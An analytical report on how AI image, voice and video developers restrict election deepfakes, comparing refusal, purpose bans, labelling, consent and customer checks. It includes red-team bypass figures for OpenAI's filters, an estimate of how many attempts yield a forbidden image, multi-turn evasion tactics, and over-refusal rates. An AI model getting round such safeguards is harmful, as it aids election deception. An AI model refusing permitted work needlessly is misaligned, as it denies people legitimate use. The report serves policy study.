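Lingo Telecom could have stopped the fake Biden call only after somebody had recorded it. The developer of a voice or video generator can act earlier, because the fake is made with its software. The developer has five main choices: withhold the capability from everyone, prohibit its use for certain purposes, require a label, require the consent of the person depicted, or limit access to customers it has checked. Most companies combine these, and several have changed their combination since 2024.

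### Refusing the capability to everyone

Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI blocked its image generator DALL·E from depicting any real person. OpenAI (2024) estimates that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, J.D. Vance and Tim Walz in the month before the vote. A ban like this protects people who would never have learned that someone had faked a picture of them, and the company doesn't have to guess why a user wants the picture. But it also blocks pictures for satire or history lessons, and pictures of people who would have agreed to appear.

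OpenAI dropped the ban on 25 March 2025, when it launched a more realistic image generator in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the new tool would depict adult public figures unless they opted out, though limits on violent, hateful and erotic images remained. OpenAI wanted to allow educational, historical, satirical and political images. Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explains her reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She thinks that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create, and that people who dwell on the worst case forget the small everyday pleasures a ban destroys. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may also have felt pressure to keep up with competitors such as xAI, which had fewer restrictions.

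Refusals have a measurable drawback, because they also block some permitted requests. OpenAI tested the new generator on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round its rules. With filters on requests and finished images, 4.5 percent of the tests produced a forbidden image, and the system wrongly refused 5.9 percent of permitted requests. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse, forbidden images fell to 2.9 percent but wrong refusals rose to 14.4 percent. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, the extra refusals changed each figure by only 0.3 points. The tests covered every kind of forbidden image, so they don't measure the trade-off for politicians alone.

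AI attack ads multiplied in the midterms about a year after the change, but the timing does not show that the change caused them. The ads that attracted the most attention were videos, the change concerned still images, and campaigns had many other suppliers.

### Refusing certain purposes

A developer can also sell the capability and forbid some uses of it. In January 2024, OpenAI barred chatbots that pretend to be real people. It also barred applications for political campaigning, because it did not yet know how persuasive personalized messages might be. Within days it suspended the startup Delphi, which a political action committee supporting the presidential candidate Dean Phillips had hired to build Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Phillips in live conversation. NY1's *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) reports that the bot told users it was an AI tool and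 not the real Phillips, and that Delphi said it had mistakenly thought OpenAI's terms allowed it. OpenAI's spokeswoman cited the bans on campaigning and on impersonating people without consent (International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*). OpenAI thus refused a disclosed use that supporters of labelling might have offered as a good example.

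A rule about purposes protects areas where harm is large and hard to reverse, such as elections, where people can't easily take back their votes. The rule is hard to enforce because a request rarely reveals its purpose. A realistic picture of a senator on a farm could illustrate a school project or an attack ad. The developer has to rely on classifiers, patterns in account activity, and outsiders who notice the result. Dean.Bot was easy to catch because it had its own public website.

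OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, still bans campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* narrows "campaigning" to producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to generate emails, robocalls or personalized ads, even if a person reviews each message. The ban applies to ordinary users as well as campaigns.

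OpenAI defends this ban in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) on the grounds that the public, policymakers, campaigns and companies are still working out norms for AI in politics. Someone who holds any of the three views could accept this as a reason to wait for a while. But OpenAI gives no test for when the wait should end, and if supporters of labelling are right, people can't develop a norm for a practice they never see.

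Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, instead narrowed its restrictions. In May 2024 it banned all campaigning and lobbying (Anthropic, 2024). From September 2025 it replaced that rule with bans on deceptive or disruptive uses and on targeting voters (*Usage policy update*, Anthropic, 2025), after users complained that the blanket ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. This change was less risky for Anthropic than it would have been for OpenAI, because Anthropic's models don't generate images, video or audio.

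ElevenLabs also banned campaigning in 2024, and forbade users to mimic the voices of candidates and elected officials (ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024)). Taken literally, the second rule would have forbidden Jennifer Wexton's voice clone, although in the same statement ElevenLabs takes pride in helping lawmakers "reclaim their voices". ElevenLabs presumably meant unauthorized mimicry. Banning AI for a particular purpose tends to rule out good uses like hers unless the company also considers consent.

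### Allowing it with a label

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids impersonating someone "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". A user breaks that rule only by both failing to disclose the impersonation and intending to deceive. Eric Adams's office did not disclose in its calls that the mayor's voice was imitated, but it could argue that it wanted to tell Mandarin speakers about jobs, not to mislead them about which languages he speaks. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter about elections. It prohibits content that falsely appears to come from a candidate, including synthetic media "not disclosed as synthetic". Elsewhere it exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from its ban on impersonation. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026).

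A rule requiring labels leaves room for satire and protects viewers who see and understand the label. It fails when the label is lost in reposting or, as in the Talarico ad, doesn't tell viewers which words are real. It is also hard to enforce, because the developer can't see what customers do with a file after they download it. The developer can add hidden marks itself. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark to its images, and has previewed a public tool that checks for both. These marks help a reporter who is already suspicious far more than a voter scrolling through a feed, and OpenAI concedes that they are not a complete solution to election deception.

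A notice lasts longer when it is built into the look of the picture. In October 2026, OpenAI began returning cartoons when users ask for images that depict election interference or might discourage voting. Cropping the image doesn't remove the cartoon style, so it works rather like the metallic voice that Civox gave Ashley. Satirists can still make their jokes, only without realistic images. Someone could still ask another company's program for a realistic version, but that takes deliberate effort.

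### Allowing it with consent

OpenAI now forbids using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A consent rule protects what Kirkpatrick calls a person's authority over their own likeness, and it would allow Wexton's voice clone without a special exception. But it does little to protect the audience, since the calls in Adams's cloned voice could still mislead listeners even though he had consented. A strict consent rule would also let politicians veto satire that uses their likeness.

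Customers can lie about consent, or a middleman can assume it, as Paul Carpenter says he did when he made the recording for the Biden robocall. ElevenLabs responded to the robocall by blocking certain voices outright. GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott’s AI voice speaking* reports that the company's list of "no-go" voices began in February 2024 with candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain. By the autumn it covered hundreds of politicians and celebrities. Such a list protects famous people but would not have included the German executive whose voice a thief imitated in 2019.

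OpenAI's opt-out for public figures treats silence as permission, which puts the burden of objecting on the person depicted. A president has a legal staff to handle this, but a candidate for county commissioner may not learn that the opt-out list exists until after a fake has appeared.

### Allowing it only to customers the developer has checked

OpenAI normally required developers to get its approval for their applications until October 2022, and to register them until November 2022, according to the changelog in its policies. It now requires approval for a few sensitive groups, such as police and intelligence agencies. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) requires government bodies to get written approval, which covers only the services and uses the company specifies. Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's public mission if it considers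 the safeguards adequate.

Checking customers' identities makes exposure more likely, which matters most if cost and incentives drive misuse. After the fake Biden call, ElevenLabs' classifier rated a cleaned-up copy of the recording an 84 percent match with its technology, and the company banned the account responsible, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). Banning an account deters misuse much less if the user can open another under a false name.

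However, a verified customer can still deceive people. The Republican committee behind the Talarico ad would pass any identity check, and Kramer got his recording through somebody else. People who worry about erosion also object that verification would reserve realistic fakes for parties, large advertisers and public bodies, the users whose example they fear most.

### How well the rules held

Companies supply much of the evidence that they kept their election promises. OpenAI's 250,000 refusals show that its filter blocked requests, but not how many pictures got past it. Tuquero reports some failures alongside the experts' praise for companies' precautions. PolitiFact found that Meta AI easily produced images that could have supported the false story about Haitians eating pets. The Washington Post found that ChatGPT would write campaign messages aimed at particular voters, although OpenAI's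 rules forbade it. That test dates from August 2023, so it is weak evidence of how the company enforced its election-year rules.

Woolley and Trauthig are harsher. They cite evidence that candidates, campaigns and foreign groups were getting around OpenAI's guidelines, and conclude that self-regulation won't prevent malicious use. The two assessments are compatible, because a filter can stop casual users and visible institutions even if a determined group gets around it.

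A user's purpose is harder to recognize when the user spreads it over many messages. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 600 election prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, with campaign content now among the legitimate ones. Two Claude models responded appropriately 100 and 99.8 percent of the time. In longer simulated conversations that copied the tactics of influence operations, the figures fell to 94 and 90 percent.

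OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) reports on 3,112 pictures that ChatGPT Images 2.0 made in its standard mode from prompts designed to break the rules. Of these, 685 did break the rules, and the filters missed 27. If each attempt independently had a 27 in 3,112 chance of success, a user would need about 80 attempts for a 50% chance of getting at least one forbidden image. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company might suspend the account first, but a determined user could make 80 attempts in an afternoon.

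Customers refused by one AI developer can also turn to another. In June, Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that xAI had no clear election policies, that Meta's election statement did not cover safeguards for its own AI models, and that Microsoft did not appear to have updated its 2024 commitments. Google described rules for its search, advertising and video platforms but did not say what stops people from making deceptive content with its generators.

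### What a refusal gains

A simple model shows how much depends on the dispute about norms. Let *b* be the benefit of one permitted use, *s* the number of extra misuses it causes elsewhere by its example, and *H* the harm of each misuse. Permitting the use is then worth *b* − *sH*. If the developer refuses, a share *d* of refused users go to another tool and do the same thing there, which is worth *d*(*b* − *sH*). The gain from refusing is the second amount minus the first:

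(1 − *d*)(*sH* − *b*).

The three views disagree about *s*. People who fear erosion think it is positive. Supporters of labelling think it is negative because each open use prevents some hidden ones. Those who stress cost and incentives think it is near zero. For illustration, the table assumes that a permitted use is worth $2,000 and that each misuse does $50,000 of harm.

| View | *s* | Gain if nobody goes elsewhere | If half do | If 90% do |
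|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong erosion | 0.10 | $3,000 | $1,500 | $300 |
| Weak erosion | 0.02 | −$1,000 | −$500 | −$100 |
| Cost and incentives | 0 | −$2,000 | −$1,000 | −$200 |
| Better norm | −0.10 | −$7,000 | −$3,500 | −$700 |

A developer could believe that permitting a deceptive use erodes the norm against deception and still be right to permit it. Refusing is better only if *s*, the number of extra misuses per permitted use, is greater than *b*/*H*, the benefit of a permitted use divided by the harm of a misuse. In this example, that threshold is one extra misuse for every 25 permitted uses. For Wexton's clone, *b* is very large, so the erosion would have to be enormous to justify refusal.

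As *d* rises, the gain or loss in the table shrinks towards zero but never changes sign, so if refusing is right when nobody can go elsewhere, it is still right when most people can, though it matters less. This is the flaw in the common argument that refusing is pointless because customers will go elsewhere. The two suspended candidate chatbots suggest that *d* is between zero and one. AI News reports that Delphi moved Dean.Bot to open-source tools before it went offline. Kennedy's chatbot returned with a new supplier.

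That conclusion holds only if the fake made elsewhere is no worse than the one the developer refused. Suppose the other tool adds no watermark and its users tend to drop the label, so that each fake causes 0.2 extra misuses instead of 0.1. The gain from refusing is then $3,000 − *d* × $8,000, which is negative if more than 37.5 percent of users leave. A developer with unusually good safeguards therefore has a better argument for permitting a doubtful use than a careless developer does.

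#### Misuse of the developer's own tool

The model includes only misuse that a permitted use inspires elsewhere. But a program that can make a labelled clip of a senator can also make an unlabelled one, so it can cause harm even if nobody imitates the permitted use. Suppose that *s* is zero and that for every 20 honest customers, one customer uses the same tool to deceive people. The expected harm per honest customer is $50,000 ÷ 20 = $2,500, which is more than the $2,000 benefit. Even someone who doubts that norms matter might therefore favour refusal.

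The answer changes if honest and dishonest customers react differently to a refusal. If 20 percent of honest customers and 90 percent of dishonest ones go elsewhere, refusing prevents only $250 of harm and loses $1,600 of benefit. Any policy that separates the two groups is worth more than a general refusal, which is the main attraction of verification and of tracing misuse to an account.

#### The signal that a refusal sends

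A refusal can also influence people who never made a request. When OpenAI suspended Delphi, any campaign could read in the newspapers that a leading AI company considered candidate chatbots unacceptable, even labelled ones. If each refusal prevents *r* misuses in this way, it adds *rH* to the gain. This term does not shrink as *d* rises, so a refusal could be worthwhile even if every refused customer went elsewhere.

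Nobody knows how large *r* is. Kramer ordered the Biden recording the day after Dean.Bot went offline, though he may not have heard about the suspension. A refusal that only one user sees can hardly signal anything to others. *r* could also be negative, because when everyone knows that people evade a ban, they learn that evasion is normal, just as they learn from litter on the floor that littering is normal. Relaxing a rule sends a signal too. Jang recognized that people might take the 2025 change as "OpenAI lowering its safety standards".

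### One request under five policies

A campaign might ask for a labeled, realistic clip of its opponent reading out posts he actually wrote. Such a clip would be like the Talarico ad, but without the invented remarks.

| Policy | Answer | What the answer overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the capability | No | The posts are real and voters may want to know about them |
| Refuse campaigning | No | A comedian could order the same clip as satire |
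| Require a label | Yes | Some viewers will miss the label or see a copy without it |
| Require consent | No | Politicians could block realistic satire of themselves |
| Check the customer | Yes | A known customer can still mislead people |

The companies would also differ over the clip. OpenAI would refuse if it was an ad for wide distribution, and ElevenLabs' 2024 rules would forbid the voice. Google's rule seems to permit the clip because the campaign discloses its use of AI. Anthropic could not make the clip, but its current rules would probably let Claude help write the label and the narrator's script.

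To apply the model, we need to know what the clip offers that the alternatives don't. Voters would learn the same facts if the campaign showed the posts on screen or had a narrator read them. The deepfake adds only the impression that the candidate is saying these things now, in that tone, which is the part Farid considers deceptive. So the benefit to the public, as opposed to the campaign, is probably small. If it is $100 instead of $2,000, refusing is the better policy as soon as one clip in 500 causes an extra misuse.

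People who put *s* at exactly zero would still permit the clip, but they would lose little by conceding. Supporters of labelling would lose more, since they see a clearly labelled clip as a chance to set a standard. They could reasonably demand that the developer build in a large notice giving the date of each post and stating that the candidate never recorded the video. If the campaign refused these conditions, it would be hard to believe that it only wanted to inform voters.

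### When disclosure would defeat the purpose

Police decoys are a harder case, because the deception is deliberate and arguably beneficial. Suppose a detective poses online as a 14-year-old to find adults who try to meet children for sex, and wants an AI-made photograph for the profile. A real child's picture would expose that child to the suspects. An invented face avoids this, provided it doesn't resemble a real person. But labeling the photograph as AI-made would reveal the decoy and end the investigation.

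A blanket refusal or a strict labeling rule would forbid the detective's decoy picture of a teenager. A consent rule would allow it, since the picture shows no real person, but would also allow a predator to use such a picture to pose as a teenager. To allow the detective's use and forbid the predator's, a developer would have to check who the customer is.

Current policies mostly leave such a case to the company's discretion. OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation in general, and it bans law enforcement uses it hasn't approved, but it may grant a partner an exception for a specific use on written terms. When its image generator launched in March 2025, OpenAI let users create realistic images of invented children but not edit photographs of children, so the tool could make such a picture. ElevenLabs would have to approve any police use of its voices. Google allows exceptions where substantial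 public benefits outweigh the harms.

Anthropic's rules are a poor fit for police decoys who pose as children. The rules list generating content "designed to impersonate a minor" as an example of banned help with grooming children. A detective who used Claude to write a decoy's messages would be doing what those words describe, but in order to catch a groomer. Anthropic could agree on different terms in a government contract, but a detective not covered by one would have to assume that this use is banned.

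Even if police can't tell the suspect about an AI decoy, they could tell a supervisor or a judge beforehand, the defence after an arrest, and the public through a yearly count of such decoys. Detectives should also keep the original file and the instructions that produced it, so that a court can check whether they made the supposed child look like an adult. Under the definition used in this report, this is still an undisclosed use, although one with outside supervision, because the person it deceives is not told.

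On the erosion view, the yearly count carries some risk, because it would show the public that a respected institution deceives people with AI. But undercover work is much older than AI, and people already know that police may lie about who they are when others may not. A decoy photograph probably does little to change how people see this. A faked recording of an accomplice confessing, which detectives might play to a suspect, is far more dangerous, since it attributes a false statement to a real person and could lead the suspect to confess falsely. An approval that covers "investigative deception" would permit both, so the developer should approve only the decoy photograph.

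### Rules that all three views can accept

Hidden imitation for fraud or to keep people from voting is the easiest case. It has no benefit worth protecting, so all three views support a ban, and the four companies' rules already prohibit at least the fraud. All three views can also accept a use like Wexton's, in which the person depicted consents and the audience knows AI is being used, because it has a large benefit and sets a good example.

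Developers could also make every realistic fake traceable, with a watermark the customer can't switch off and records that link it to an account. Supporters of labelling could then expose people who leave the notice off, and the higher chance of exposure would address the concerns of those who stress incentives. People worried that disclosed uses erode the norm against deception could agree too, because a hidden watermark doesn't advertise the practice. The records would threaten the privacy of dissidents and other vulnerable users, so a company should release them only under clear legal rules.

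All three could accept a requirement that any label on a realistic fake of a real person identify the invented words. This would not settle whether the fake should exist, but it would fix the defect in the Talarico ad that a larger "AI generated" notice would not. If a customer can't meet the requirement, the developer could offer a cartoon or an obviously artificial voice instead.

Companies should also publish how many requests they refused and why, which kinds of customers received exceptions, and how many forbidden fakes they later found in circulation. OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations since 2024, but Woolley and Trauthig found that this was far from the industry norm. Regular enforcement figures would show campaigns that hidden fakes have consequences and let outsiders check the companies' claims.

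The views still conflict over realistic, labelled deepfakes of opponents who have not consented. A developer that permits them is betting that *s* is small or negative, while one that refuses them is betting that *s* is larger than *b*/*H*. Developers could learn something about *s* by changing their rule on these deepfakes in different countries at different times, outside election periods, and counting unlabelled fakes made with other companies' tools before and after each change. OpenAI changed its rule on public figures for all users at once in March 2025, which left no comparison group.
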